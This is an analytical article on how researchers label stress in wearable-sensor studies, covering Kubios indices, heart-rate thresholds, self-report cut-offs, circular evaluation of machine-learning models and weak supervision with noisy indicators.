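The index depends directly on pulse. If the most common interval between heartbeats drops from 0.90 to 0.70 seconds, a rise in pulse from about 67 to 86 beats per minute, the index increases from 56 to 71 even when the other two terms stay the same.

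Ahmadi and colleagues give the normal range as 50 to 150, while Brisinda and colleagues give 80 to 150 at rest, with values 1.5 to 2 times higher under physical or emotional stress. Kubios, a program many researchers use to analyse heart-rate variability, reports the square root of the index, so Ahmadi and colleagues took the square root of 150, about 12.2, as their cut-off. They labelled any minute above it "high stress". In the example above, the square roots are 7.5 and 14.1, so the calm stretch is normal and the strained one is high.

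In Brisinda and colleagues' healthy volunteers, the Kubios version of the index averaged 16.0 during daily activity and 15.3 during deep, dreamless sleep. Even the sleep average was above the cut-off used to label nurses as highly stressed. Brisinda and colleagues note that the Kubios values were higher than expected from the original scale, and their choice of processing may explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a cut-off that fits Baevsky's scale may not work on Kubios values.

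Kubios also offers a broader score, the SNS index, meant to measure sympathetic nerve activity. It combines mean heart rate, the Baevsky index and SD2, a measure of the slower variations between beats. Kubios calculates how many standard deviations each value is from its average in healthy people at rest, then combines the three results using undisclosed weights. A settings file published by the research centre Eurac lists the averages as a heart rate of 64.8 beats a minute (standard deviation 6.4), a Baevsky index of 9.66 in Kubios's units (2.59) and an SD2 of 68% (16). A score of 0 means average resting activity, and Brisinda and colleagues describe scores within two standard deviations of that as normal.

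Rott and colleagues labelled every interval with a score above 1 as "stress", a cut-off taken from the literature on Kubios. In Brisinda and colleagues' data, the score averaged 2.30 during daily activity, with a standard deviation of 1.64. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about four in five of these healthy people would count as stressed during daily activity. In deep sleep, with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.22, nearly four in ten would. The volunteers had gone without coffee and cigarettes for at least 24 hours, so neither can explain the high scores.

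The police officers' score rose from 2.1 before the training to 6.5 in the medium-stress scenario and 10.0 in the high-stress one. But a healthy 75-year-old on an exercise bicycle averaged 17.6 at peak effort, and the tactical training also involved physical effort.

Its name is also open to dispute. In *Does HRV represent sympathetic nervous system activity?*, Laborde, Altini and colleagues, who use Kubios in their own research and think highly of its signal processing, argue that no measure of heart-rate variability can isolate what the sympathetic nerves are doing. They cite studies in which drugs blocked the nerves. Kubios uses mean heart rate for its sympathetic score and the mean interval between beats for its parasympathetic one, but each can be calculated from the other (heart rate is 60,000 divided by the interval in milliseconds), and both reflect a mixture of influences. Laborde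 and colleagues recommend measuring sympathetic activity by other means, such as electrical recordings of how long the heart takes to start ejecting blood.

### STREL: two cut-offs on the same days

STREL is a careful attempt to label everyday stress by a heart-rate threshold. Rott and colleagues recruited 14 leaders of Dutch emergency-care units and 10 leaders of Swiss special police forces. Each wore a chest strap and a sports watch for four days, including at night. The four days were one critical workday, two standard workdays and a day off. On the critical workday, the police leaders protected a very important person or guarded a high-value detainee, and the medical leaders managed critical incidents. At the end of each day, an experimenter talked with the participant about the day and noted stressful events, happy moments and periods of relaxation.

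The researchers first divided each day into five-minute intervals and labelled the activity in each one. Position, speed and step rate helped to distinguish driving from cycling, and cycling from sitting. They then set aside all the intervals of physical activity, because exercise raises the pulse without mental stress. For each remaining interval they took the mean heart rate and subtracted the person's baseline for that day:

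$$NHR = HR - HR_{\text{baseline}}$$

An interval gets the label "stress" if

$$NHR > 2\cdot SD$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation of that person's seated NHR values on that day. The baseline itself, NHR = 0, stands for no stress. Rott and colleagues argue that only about 2.5% of ordinary fluctuations would exceed the cut-off, as in a conventional significance test. The parallel is loose, because the standard deviation includes whatever stressful intervals the day contained. A turbulent day therefore raises its own cut-off.

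The police leader T005 illustrates the rule and how far it can diverge from the Kubios index. On his critical day he had to monitor a person of interest at a public event and had argued with his ex-partner before the shift. His baseline heart rate was 69 beats a minute, and his average while seated was 94.9, nearly 26 beats higher. Both methods labelled about 90% of his seated intervals "stress".

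One man mostly relaxed and watched television on his day off. His baseline was 83 and his average about 87. The heart-rate rule labelled 10% of his intervals "stress", and the Kubios index labelled 100%.

| T005, seated intervals | Baseline (beats/min) | Average (beats/min) | "Stress" by heart-rate rule | "Stress" by Kubios index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical workday | 69 | 95 | about 90% | about 90% |
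| Day off | 83 | 87 | 10% | 100% |

The Kubios result follows almost directly from the norms. A pulse of 87 is about three and a half standard deviations above the resting average of 64.8, so heart rate alone raises the score. Rott and colleagues make a similar point when they attribute the result to the lack of a personal baseline. They also write that the index does not directly use heart rate, but Laborde and colleagues and Brisinda and colleagues both say that mean heart rate is one of its three inputs.

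Subtracting a personal baseline also makes the rule poorly suited to stress that lasts all day, though it can pick out intervals that stand out from the rest of the day. T005's baseline was 14 beats per minute higher on the day off than on the critical day. If his readings were roughly normally distributed, as Rott and colleagues report, the shares of 90% and 10% imply cut-offs of about 85 on the critical day and 95 on the day off. A seated pulse of 90 would then be labelled "stress" on the critical day and "not stress" on the day off. Rott and colleagues suggest that hours of television, snacks and caffeine raised the baseline on the day off, which is plausible. But if a worry had kept his pulse up all day, the rule would have subtracted that increase too.

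### Checking the STREL labels

To validate the heart-rate labels, Rott and colleagues compared them with labels from the Kubios index. For each set, they fitted a statistical model that used the type of day, time of day, sleep, movement, personality and workload ratings to predict whether an interval would be labelled "stress". The two models had several main predictors in common. On critical days, the odds of a "stress" label (the chance of getting the label divided by the chance of not getting it) were 1.7 times as high in the afternoon as in the morning with the heart-rate labels, and 1.8 times as high with the Kubios labels.

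This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both sets of labels come from the same heartbeats. Anything that speeds up the heart, such as coffee, excitement or a fever, shifts both in the same direction. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. If the Kubios cut-off of 1 labels most healthy people as stressed on an ordinary day, it is also a poor standard.

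The daily debriefings are more independent, since the participants' accounts don't come from the chest strap. They support the heart-rate rule over the Kubios index for T005, who described a quiet day in front of the television, and for T025, an emergency-care leader who ran and cycled on her day off and otherwise rested. The heart-rate rule labelled 30% of T025's seated time "stress", and the Kubios index labelled 61%. Rott and colleagues explain that heart-rate variability can stay low long after exercise, while the pulse recovers within minutes.

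However, one conversation at the end of the day can't be used to check a five-minute label. It can show that 100% is absurd for a day of television, but not whether 30% is a better figure for T025 than 15% or 45%. The debriefings had also helped determine which intervals counted as seated. A data scientist matched the notes to the sensor readings to decide when someone was driving, cycling or walking, and he treated a raised pulse as further evidence of physical activity. So neither the debriefings nor the heart rate data were fully independent of the labels they were later used to check.

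Rott and colleagues also used the debriefings to judge whether a high reading was unpleasant, which heart rate alone can't show. They interpret a high reading on a workday as distress and one on a day off as "eustress", or pleasant excitement. The distinction matters because their rule produces many "stress" labels on days off. In the model based on heart-rate labels, the odds of "stress" on the morning of a day off were about four times those on the morning of a critical day, with the other predictors held equal. Being away from work more than halved the odds, which offsets part of that gap.

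A skeptic could reply that no reading on a day off would then count against the rule, because a low heart rate would mean the participant was relaxed and a high one would mean the participant was enjoying the day. Rott and colleagues interpret the Kubios index differently, treating its high readings on T005's day off as false positives. They can justify this in his case, because he spent the day watching television and described nothing exciting. For the group, the evidence for eustress is that participants spoke of happy moments on their days off. Rott and colleagues also report that the excitement subsides during the day. On days off, the odds do fall by about 11% from morning to afternoon in the model with heart-rate labels, but they hardly change in the model with Kubios labels.

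Their best reply is that "stress" labels were more common on days that participants rated as more mentally demanding. Participants gave these ratings at the end of each day in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating went with about 1.6 times the odds of a "stress" label. The ratings use neither the heartbeats nor the debriefings, so the labels are unlikely to be pure noise. But higher ratings of physical demand also went with more "stress" labels, by a factor of about 1.4, even though the researchers had left out all physical activity. The strongest statistical link was with small bursts of steps within the seated intervals. Rott and colleagues explain this by saying that leaders get up more often when a mission is demanding.

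They reply that 24 people is a moderate number but that the model has considerable depth because it draws on 12,709 five-minute intervals. Those intervals add less information than their number suggests, because a person's pulse at 10:05 is usually close to their pulse at 10:00. Participants also rated mental demand only once a day, so the link with mental demand is based on only 93 days of ratings.

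The resulting label means roughly "unusually aroused while sitting down, compared with the rest of the day". That is useful to know about a police leader, but it supports a claim about stress only when combined with the debriefings.

### The circular test

Rott and colleagues recommend their labels for training and testing machine-learning models. But they computed the labels from heart rate and the day's baseline, so a model that receives both as input can compute the labels too. Testing such a model against the labels is circular, because the model can score very highly by learning the formula, whether or not the formula has anything to do with stress.

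In a hypothetical set of 1,000 windows, the wearer is truly stressed in 200. A heart-rate threshold labels 120 of those 200 as "stress", along with 160 of the other 800.

| | Truly stressed | Not stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold label: stress | 120 | 160 |
| Threshold label: not stress | 80 | 640 |

A model that exactly copies the threshold matches every label, so it scores 100%. It is right about the wearer's actual state in 760 of the 1,000 windows (120 stressed and 640 not stressed), or 76%. A model that always outputs "not stressed" would be right 80% of the time. The copy raises an alarm in 280 windows, and the wearer is stressed in only 120 of them, or 43%.

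The threshold in this example catches 60% of the stressed windows and clears 80% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 70%, against 50% for the model that never raises an alarm. The test can't measure this accuracy because it doesn't include the true state. A perfect stress detector scored against the same labels would disagree with them in 240 windows and score 76%, so a researcher comparing the two models would pick the one that copies the threshold.

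Testing on new people doesn't reveal the problem either, because the same formula labels their windows. The alarms also become less reliable if stress is rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 windows were truly stressed and the threshold made errors at the same rates, it would label 30 of them correctly and raise 190 false alarms. About 14% of the alarms would be real, but a model that copied the threshold would still score 100% against its labels.

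Researchers seldom give the model the exact index that produced the labels, so the circularity is partly hidden. Ziyadidegan, Sasangohar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Occupational Stress in ICU Nurses*, recorded 28 nurses over a 12-hour shift. They used the Baevsky index to define stress events and a motion sensor to separate mental stress from combined mental and physical stress. The three features that best predicted these events, including RMSSD, were all measures of heart-rate variability.

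Their model reached an AUC of 85.46 out of 100. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen stress event higher than a randomly chosen stretch without one, so guessing would give 50. RMSSD and the Baevsky index summarise the same heartbeat intervals, and when the intervals become more alike, RMSSD usually falls and the Baevsky index rises. A high AUC therefore shows that some summaries of the heartbeat predict another, which would be true whether the heartbeat changed because of critical illness or climbing stairs. Ziyadidegan and colleagues conclude that the technique "shows promise in assessing occupational mental stress", but the AUC can't support that conclusion.

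Some tests that look circular are legitimate because they answer a different question. If a model uses the pulse from a cheap wristband to reproduce labels computed from a chest strap, a high score shows that the wristband can replace the chest strap for producing those labels, which is useful to a company that makes wristbands. The score doesn't show whether the labels measure stress.

The comparison is less circular if the model or analysis uses signals that played no part in the label. Ahmadi and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in their study of nurses. Their label, the Baevsky index for each minute, correlated at 0.35 with heart rate. Each additional beat per minute multiplied the odds of a "high stress" minute by 1.10, so ten more beats multiplied them by about 2.6. The researchers had expected a positive correlation because sympathetic nerve activity should raise both. But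 a faster pulse also shortens the most common interval between beats, which is in the denominator of the index, so they would have found a positive correlation even if nerve activity had no effect.

Skin conductance and skin temperature are better tests because they don't come from the heartbeat. The size of the skin conductance responses did not correlate with the index, heart rate or skin temperature, and it had no detectable effect on the odds of a "high stress" minute (estimated odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.23). Skin temperature did correlate with the index, at 0.49, but in an unexpected direction. The nurses' wrists were warmer in minutes the index marked as stressful, whereas under laboratory stress the fingers cool and wrist temperature changes little.

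Ahmadi and colleagues offer several explanations. Nurses wear gloves, which trap heat, and wash their hands often, which cools the skin and can disturb the skin conductance sensor. They also walk around and get tired, and their stress may last for hours, whereas a laboratory test takes 15 minutes. Any of these could hide a real link between the index and stress. They could equally have produced the high index values, and without a separate measure of stress there is no way to tell which happened.

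The paper's summary nevertheless lists "stress" as correlated with heart rate and skin temperature, and it suggests that the two might be used to detect stress in real time once researchers have validated them. The study's actual finding is that the Baevsky index correlated with them. Ahmadi and colleagues recommend that future studies test whether the index agrees with the stress people say they feel.

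## Labelling by what people say they feel

A nurse's Baevsky index may be above the cut-off because she is worried, tired or climbing stairs, and the obvious way to find out which is to ask her. Asking is also the right method under Lazarus and Folkman's appraisal theory, which defines stress as a person's own judgement that a situation demands too much of them. Neither the number of patients on a ward nor a heart rate from a wristband measures that judgement. Two nurses with the same patients and the same pulse may judge their situations differently, so one may be stressed while the other is not.

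If stress is a feeling, a sincere "I'm not stressed" should be trusted over any sensor reading, much as a patient's word should be trusted over a scan on whether something hurts. Self-reports also have a practical advantage over labels based on bodily thresholds. Researchers don't calculate self-reports from the heartbeat, so a model can't match them by relearning a formula.

The argument is strongest for what a person feels when asked. In *The Validity of Daily Self-Assessed Perceived Stress Measured Using Smartphones*, healthy people rated their stress daily, but a rating of a whole day also depends on memory. To get closer to the feeling, researchers use momentary self-reports, which are short questions about current feelings that people answer several times a day, usually on a phone. Researchers still have to make several decisions to turn those answers into labels.

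### From an answer to a label

In *Continuous Detection of Physiological Stress with Commodity Hardware*, Mishra, Pope and colleagues (2020) had 27 students wear a chest strap costing under $60 for three days of their daily lives. Every 30 minutes, a wrist device prompted them to rate their stress over the last ten minutes, from 1 ("None") to 5 ("Extremely High"), and to answer three other short questions. The questions disappeared if a student didn't respond within five minutes. The researchers discarded responses if the student had left every question at its default or had finished all four in under three seconds. That left 1,246 responses, about 46 per student.

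A single question is a limited measure of stress. To support using one, Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a one-question rating correlated at 0.57 with the Perceived Stress Scale, a standard ten-question survey. But that survey asks about the past month, so the correlation is little evidence that one question can measure stress over ten minutes. The researchers also compared the stress ratings with answers to "How do you feel right now?", expecting stressed students to feel worse. The correlation was −0.55 overall, but it ranged from −0.81 for one student to 0.05 for another. Some students may have answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions. The researchers kept everyone's answers, reasoning that a person can be stressed without feeling bad about it.

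The researchers labelled a rating "stress" if it was above the median of that student's ratings and "not stress" otherwise. They then applied the label to the sensor data from the ten minutes before the answer. The strap recorded only one minute in every three to save the battery, so each answer gave the same label to three or four separate minutes. If a student had an angry two-minute phone call and rated the period a 4, which was above their median, all of those minutes became "stress", although the strap may not have recorded any of the call.

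Choosing which stretch of data a self-report should label is hard because, as *Monitoring stress with a wrist device using context* explains, it is hard to tell when an episode of stress begins, how long it lasts and how intense it is. A long stretch includes calm minutes, and a short one may miss the episode.

### Where to cut the scale

A cut can be the same for everyone or set for each person. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, rate their stress once a day for a week on a scale from 1 to 5. The fixed cut labels every rating above 3 "stress". The personal cut, the rule Mishra and colleagues used, labels every rating above the person's own median "stress". Ana's median is 2 and Ben's is 4.

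| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed cut | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Personal cut | – | stress | – | stress | – | – | – |
| Ben's rating | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed cut | stress | stress | stress | stress | stress | – | – |
| Personal cut | – | – | stress | – | stress | – | – |

The two rules disagree on five of the 14 days. Under the personal cut, Ana's 3 on Tuesday counts as stress and Ben's 4 on the same day does not. This makes sense if their weeks were equally hard and Ana tends to give lower ratings. But if Ben spent the week looking after a dying parent, the personal cut wrongly labels most of a dreadful week "not stress". The ratings alone are not enough to tell which is the case. A personal cut also depends on a person's other answers, so a product that uses one has to collect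 ratings from each new customer first.

*A Reproducible Stress Prediction Pipeline with Mobile Sensor Data* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compares different cutoffs for labelling the same ratings as "stress". Its main data set covers 77 people who wore sensors for a week and rated their stress through the day from −3 to +3. A model using phone and wearable sensor data was tested on people it had not been trained on. Its F1 score for the "stress" class was 0.29 with the cutoff at the middle of the scale, 0.50 with the cutoff at the average of everyone's ratings, and 0.46 with the cutoff at each person's own average.

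Changing the cut nearly doubled F1 but barely moved the AUC, which was 0.52, 0.54 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. F1 rose because the averages split the classes more evenly. If a share $p$ of the labels are "stress", a program that ignores the sensors and outputs "stress" at random for a share $p$ of cases has precision and recall of $p$, so its F1 is also $p$. It would score 0.30 when 30% of the labels are "stress" and 0.50 when half of them are. An F1 score for self-reported stress therefore means little unless the researchers also give the share of "stress" labels.

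Researchers do not agree on where to divide the ratings into classes. Of the 15 earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues examined, nine used a fixed point on the scale, four used a value computed from everyone's ratings, and two used a separate value for each person. Some researchers also drop the neutral ratings, which makes the classes easier to separate. Zhang and colleagues warn that this overstates how well a detector would work, since people wearing one will often be in a neutral state.

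A model that received only the person's previous answer reached an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the model that used sensor data.

### cStress and the search for a field standard

cStress, a model by Hovsepian, al'Absi and colleagues (2015), is the best-known early attempt to measure everyday stress detection against self-reports. The researchers subtitled their paper "towards a gold standard" and describe the lack of one as a major hurdle to using wearable stress measurements in clinics. They trained the model on recordings of heartbeat and breathing from 21 people in a laboratory stress study. When they tested it on 26 people in a separate laboratory study, it found 89% of the stressed periods and raised false alarms in 5% of the others, a balanced accuracy of 92%.

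Everyday life had no schedule of stressors, so they used momentary self-reports there. Twenty people wore the sensors for a week, and the model predicted their individual answers with 72% accuracy. (Mishra and colleagues list the same figure as an F1 score, which is a different quantity.)

Mishra and colleagues found a similar drop with their cheaper strap. They trained a model on the students' own laboratory sessions, which included mental arithmetic, a book dropped behind their backs and a hand in ice water. Its F1 was 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.66 against the self-reports from daily life, where random guessing scored 0.44. Leaving out the minutes of physical activity raised the daily-life score from 0.51 to 0.62, and accounting for the previous minute's result raised it to 0.66.

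Movement and noise surely explain some of the drop, but the meaning of the label also changed between the two tests. In the laboratory, "stress" meant that the person was doing a stressful task, and in the field it meant that the person had given a high rating. A model could detect the bodily response perfectly in both places and still score worse in the field, because the response and the feeling are only loosely related. Self-reports gave researchers a common measure, but they can't tell from a 72% match how many of the mismatches were the model's errors and how many were flaws in the answers.

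### Thirty-four studies in everyday settings

*Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, July 2026) reviewed 34 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied machine learning to wearable data from healthy people in daily life. Most of the labels came from short phone surveys. Participants reported stress in 26 studies and related states such as anxiety or mood in the rest. Researchers most often surveyed them once a day, and only a few did so every two hours or every 30 minutes. Much of this research therefore trains models on people's summaries of their day, which rely more on memory than reports made in the moment do.

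The studies varied just as much in which sensor data they paired with an answer. Some used the hour around the answer, some the two hours before it, and many the whole day. Three studies used three days centred on the day of the rating. Models trained this way need data from the following day, so they can estimate stress in retrospect but can't detect it live.

Cut-offs also differed between studies. One group split a 100-point scale at 50. Another merged the top three steps of a five-point scale into "high stress" and kept the other two as "low" and "medium". Studies that set a separate cut-off for each person most often labelled a rating by whether it was above or below that person's average.

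Sharma and colleagues judged that 19 of the 34 studies had a possible leak between training and test data, most often because the same people appeared in both. They separately flagged 13 of the 28 studies where such a split matters. This kind of leak is especially damaging with self-reports because people differ so much in how they use a scale. With the fixed cut, Ana's week has no "stress" labels and Ben's has five. A model that learned to tell them apart by resting pulse could output "not stress" for Ana and "stress" for Ben every day. It would match 12 of the 14 labels (86%) without detecting anything about their days.

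On real data, Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.65 when they shuffled everyone's answers together before splitting them, so that the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The AUC was 0.52 when they tested on people who weren't in the training set.

Published F1 scores in the review range from 0.23 to 0.90. These are some of the best results that Sharma and colleagues list, with the number of people in each field data set:

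| People | Best reported result | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | accuracy 100% | yes |
| 3 | accuracy 100% | no |
| 5 | F1 0.90 | no |
| 757 | F1 0.85 | yes |
| 478 | F1 0.72 | no |
| 198 | F1 0.47 | yes |
| 11 | F1 0.47 | no |
| 1,002 | F1 0.41 | yes |

The perfect scores come from groups of ten and three people, which are too small to show much about anyone else. The largest group's score was 0.41, although that model had to choose among three levels of stress instead of two. The leak column doesn't explain the pattern either, since some suspect studies scored badly and some clean ones scored well. Differences in the question asked, the cutoff and the time window probably account for much of the spread, but the reporting makes it hard to tell. Only three of the 22 studies that sorted answers into classes gave a measure that accounts for uneven class sizes, such as AUC or balanced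 accuracy, and about half of all the studies gave no margin of error.

### Asking only when a detector fires

Many questions asked at fixed times fall on uneventful moments. Researchers can instead use a model to pick out periods that look stressful and ask about those. Hosseini, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal sensor dataset for continuous stress detection of nurses*, did this with fifteen hospital nurses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each nurse wore an Empatica wristband for about a week, giving some 1,250 hours of recordings in total. A model trained on the AffectiveRoad recordings of ten drivers marked possible episodes of stress from skin conductance, skin temperature and heart rate. At the end of the shift, each nurse received a list of up to six episodes with their times, chosen for their length. She confirmed or rejected each one, rated how stressful it had been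 and ticked the causes.

The nurses identified causes that no sensor could have supplied. Treating a Covid patient was the largest contributor to the high-stress episodes. Nurses also said that a lack of supplies worried them, but none gave it as the cause of a detected episode. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that wristbands can't detect this kind of general worry and that researchers should always combine them with interviews.

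The published table lists 359 episodes. The nurses confirmed 199, rejected 46 and left 114 unanswered, so they confirmed 81% of those they answered. One nurse confirmed 25 of 26, while another rejected 11 of the 20 she answered.

That 81% is the detector's precision. The nurses' confirmations and rejections alone aren't enough to calculate its recall, the share of stressful episodes that it found, because they don't cover the hours between the listed episodes. With the same verdicts, recall would be 91% (199 of 219) if the detector had missed 20 stressful episodes and 25% (199 of 799) if it had missed 600.

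Even the detector's precision is hard to interpret without reports from the unflagged hours. Suppose a nurse on a Covid ward would have called 80% of the stretches in her shift stressful. A detector that flagged stretches at random would then have about 80% of its flags confirmed. Asking about a few unflagged stretches would have tested this, but the researchers had already cut back the surveys to save the nurses time.

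Hosseini and colleagues gave the nurses two ways to report stress that the detector had missed. A nurse could press a button on the wristband when she felt stressed, or add an episode to the form after her shift. No nurse did either. The busy nurses probably didn't bother, though the detector may have found everything. The researchers warn that an unlabelled stretch doesn't imply a lack of stress.

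A button can also produce too many reports. Students in Mishra and colleagues' study pressed theirs 536 times. The device followed 300 of those presses with its usual questions, and students reported more stress than their own average in only 112 of those cases. Several students complained of accidental clicks, and the researchers left all the button presses out of their analysis. Some presses may still have been genuine, since a student could mark a bad moment and then give the whole ten minutes an ordinary rating.

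The gap in the nurse data also affects any model trained on it. Nurses labelled only stretches of data that resembled a stressed driver's, so a new model can learn to reject the driver model's false alarms, but it has no examples of stress that looks different. If the engineers label all the remaining hours "not stress", the new model learns to treat every stress episode the driver model missed as calm. Google also prompted people when a detector fired in its own field test.

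### Memory, reluctance and the effect of being asked

People may misremember how they felt, and the error probably grows with the delay. Hosseini and colleagues accept that asking at the end of a shift brings in some recall error, but argue that ordinary workplace surveys ask about a month or a quarter and never about a particular time, whereas their nurses saw the hour of each episode on the same day. Mishra and colleagues limited the error further by asking only about the last ten minutes. However, a prompt every 30 minutes about the last ten leaves out two thirds of the day, so an argument that ended 15 minutes before the prompt goes unrecorded. These defences apply to studies that ask often or name a time, but they do little for the once-a-day ratings that are most common in the 34 studies.

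Some people are unwilling to admit stress. *Stress can be detected during emotion-evoking smartphone use* notes that the wish to make a good impression and a habit of choosing the ends of the scale may both skew questionnaire answers. Employees have a particular motive to hide stress, because an employer could use stress records in decisions about staff, a risk that Sharma and colleagues raise. Bodily measures can be distorted too, since medication, smoking and alcohol can all affect cortisol or heart rate.

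The personal cut handles under-reporting better. If Ben takes one point off every rating to seem tougher, his median also drops by one, and Wednesday and Friday are still his "stress" days. But the cut fails if the amount he takes off depends on where he is. If he takes two points off on working days only, his ratings for the week become 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3. The median is then 3 and no rating is above it, so no day in his stressful week is labelled "stress".

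Being asked about stress can itself change how a person feels or answers. Hosseini and colleagues waited until the end of the shift to survey nurses, partly to avoid adding to their stress. *Exploring the Time Trend of Stress Levels* describes a stress-tracking phone app whose designers chose a four-question scale, hoping that a short survey would limit both this effect and missed prompts. They don't say how large the effect is. Defenders of self-report labels can argue that prompts on a fixed schedule reach people in calm and stressful moments alike, so a small constant disturbance shouldn't create a false difference between the two. This argument doesn't apply to prompts triggered by a detector, because the wearer then knows that the device has found signs of stress.

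Missed prompts are a more serious problem, because people are most likely to miss one when they are busy. Mishra and colleagues' five-minute limit keeps each answer close in time to the feeling it describes, but it also excludes students who couldn't stop what they were doing. The nurses had until the end of the shift and still left about a third of their episodes unanswered. Both studies may therefore be missing reports from the people who were most stressed.

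## Combining several imperfect indicators

When a nurse leaves a question unanswered, her wristband is still collecting data and the ward's records still show which patients she was treating. Her answers, the wristband data and the records can all be wrong, but for different reasons, so they should often be wrong at different times. Researchers who combine indicators therefore treat stress as a hidden state and each measure as a noisy sign of it, with none serving as ground truth. Google has likewise called each signal a fallible indicator.

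Suppose a heart-rate threshold gives the right label in 80% of minutes, a skin-conductance threshold in 70% and self-report in 75%. If their errors are unrelated, a simple majority vote is right in 84.5% of minutes, which beats the best of the three. To improve on a simple vote, for instance by giving more weight to the better indicators, a researcher has to know how accurate each one is. Under certain assumptions, the researcher can work this out without ground truth from how often the indicators agree with each other.

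### Estimating accuracy without the right answer

Write $Y$ for the hidden state, +1 for stressed and −1 for not stressed, and $\lambda_i$ for the vote of indicator $i$, coded the same way. The indicator's agreement with the state is

$$a_i=E[\lambda_i Y]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all minutes. The product is +1 when the vote matches the state and −1 when it doesn't, so $a$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect indicator. The share of correct votes is $(1+a)/2$. In the example, heart rate has an $a$ of 0.6, skin conductance 0.4 and self-report 0.5.

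Nobody can observe $Y$, but anyone can multiply two votes and average the result. The method makes two assumptions about errors. They are symmetric, meaning that an indicator errs equally often in stressed and calm minutes, and they are independent given the state, meaning that an error by one indicator doesn't make an error by another any more likely. Since $Y^2=1$,

$$E_{12}=E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]=E[\lambda_1Y\cdot\lambda_2Y]=a_1a_2$$

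A single product can't separate the two values, because 0.24 could be 0.6 × 0.4 or 0.8 × 0.3. A third indicator adds two more products, which makes three equations for three unknowns:

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{E_{12}E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

With the values above, $E_{12}$ is 0.24, $E_{13}$ is 0.30 and $E_{23}$ is 0.20. The formula correctly gives $\sqrt{0.24\times0.30/0.20}=0.6$ for heart rate, and the corresponding formulas give 0.4 and 0.5 for the other two indicators. The square root doesn't determine the sign, so the researcher also has to assume that the indicators do better than chance.

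The idea comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often different observers make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answer. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, works out each observer's error rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. The three-indicator formula estimates the error rates in one step. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, used it to build a labelling program that ran 170 times faster on average than earlier ones.

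*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to label training data by combining imperfect indicators, now called weak supervision. Instead of labelling examples by hand, a researcher writes short rules that vote +1 or −1 or abstain. One rule for stress could vote "stress" when the pulse is 20 beats above resting and the step counter is at zero. Another could vote according to the last self-report and abstain if there was none. A program then estimates each rule's accuracy and combines the votes into a probability, such as a 76% chance of stress, which becomes the label. *Snorkel*, which uses this approach, predicted 5.81% better with estimated accuracies than when it counted every vote equally.

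Ratner and colleagues proved that a model trained this way can improve as fast with more unlabelled data as a conventionally trained model does with more hand-labelled data. The proof assumes that, once the votes are known, the model's inputs contain no further information about the true answer, and this assumption fits stress poorly. For example, a heart-rate rule gives the same vote at 91 beats a minute as at 150, although the two readings probably carry different information about the wearer.

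### When two indicators share a cause

Heart rate and skin conductance both rise when a person walks and fall when they sit still. Suppose this makes the two sensors err together more often, while each remains as accurate as before. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 60 of 1,000 minutes. If both are wrong in 150 instead, the sensors agree in 80% of minutes rather than 62%, and $E_{12}$ rises from 0.24 to 0.60. The other two products stay the same.

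| Indicator | True $a$ | Formula, independent errors | Formula, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Skin conductance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Self-report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Self-report is the second most accurate indicator, but it now appears to be the least accurate because it disagrees with two sensors that the formula treats as independent. Heart rate appears to be right 97% of the time instead of 80%.

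The distortion also degrades the pooled label. If errors are independent, the best weight for a vote is $\ln\frac{1+a}{1-a}$. With the true values, the weights are 1.39 for heart rate, 0.85 for skin conductance and 1.10 for self-report, so any two indicators can outvote the third. With the distorted values, they are 3.64, 1.49 and 0.65. Heart rate now outweighs the other two together, so the combined label always matches the heart-rate label.

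The label also becomes far too confident. If stressed and calm minutes are equally common, and both sensors indicate stress while the wearer reports feeling calm, the distorted values put the chance of stress at 99%, but the real chance is 59%. Better weights would fix the overconfidence but not the loss of accuracy. With these shared errors, no way of combining the three indicators is right in more than 80% of minutes, which is the accuracy of heart rate alone.

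A medical simulation shows the same failure. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took four similar blood tests and an unrelated culture test. When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients but the analysis assumed they didn't, it underestimated how reliably the culture test clears healthy people. Its 95% interval contained the true value in 8.3% of simulations, compared with 96.9% when the analysis allowed for the shared errors. Torrance (1994) had described this pattern in a master's thesis, in which estimated error rates are too low for dependent observers and too high for independent ones. When a researcher pools self-report with several signals from one wristband, self-report is in the same position as the culture test.

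Keddie and colleagues also give the best defence of pooling. When they treated the culture test as perfect, as researchers do when they call one stress measure "ground truth", the interval for its accuracy never contained the true value. They conclude that assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard, even when the tests are not independent.

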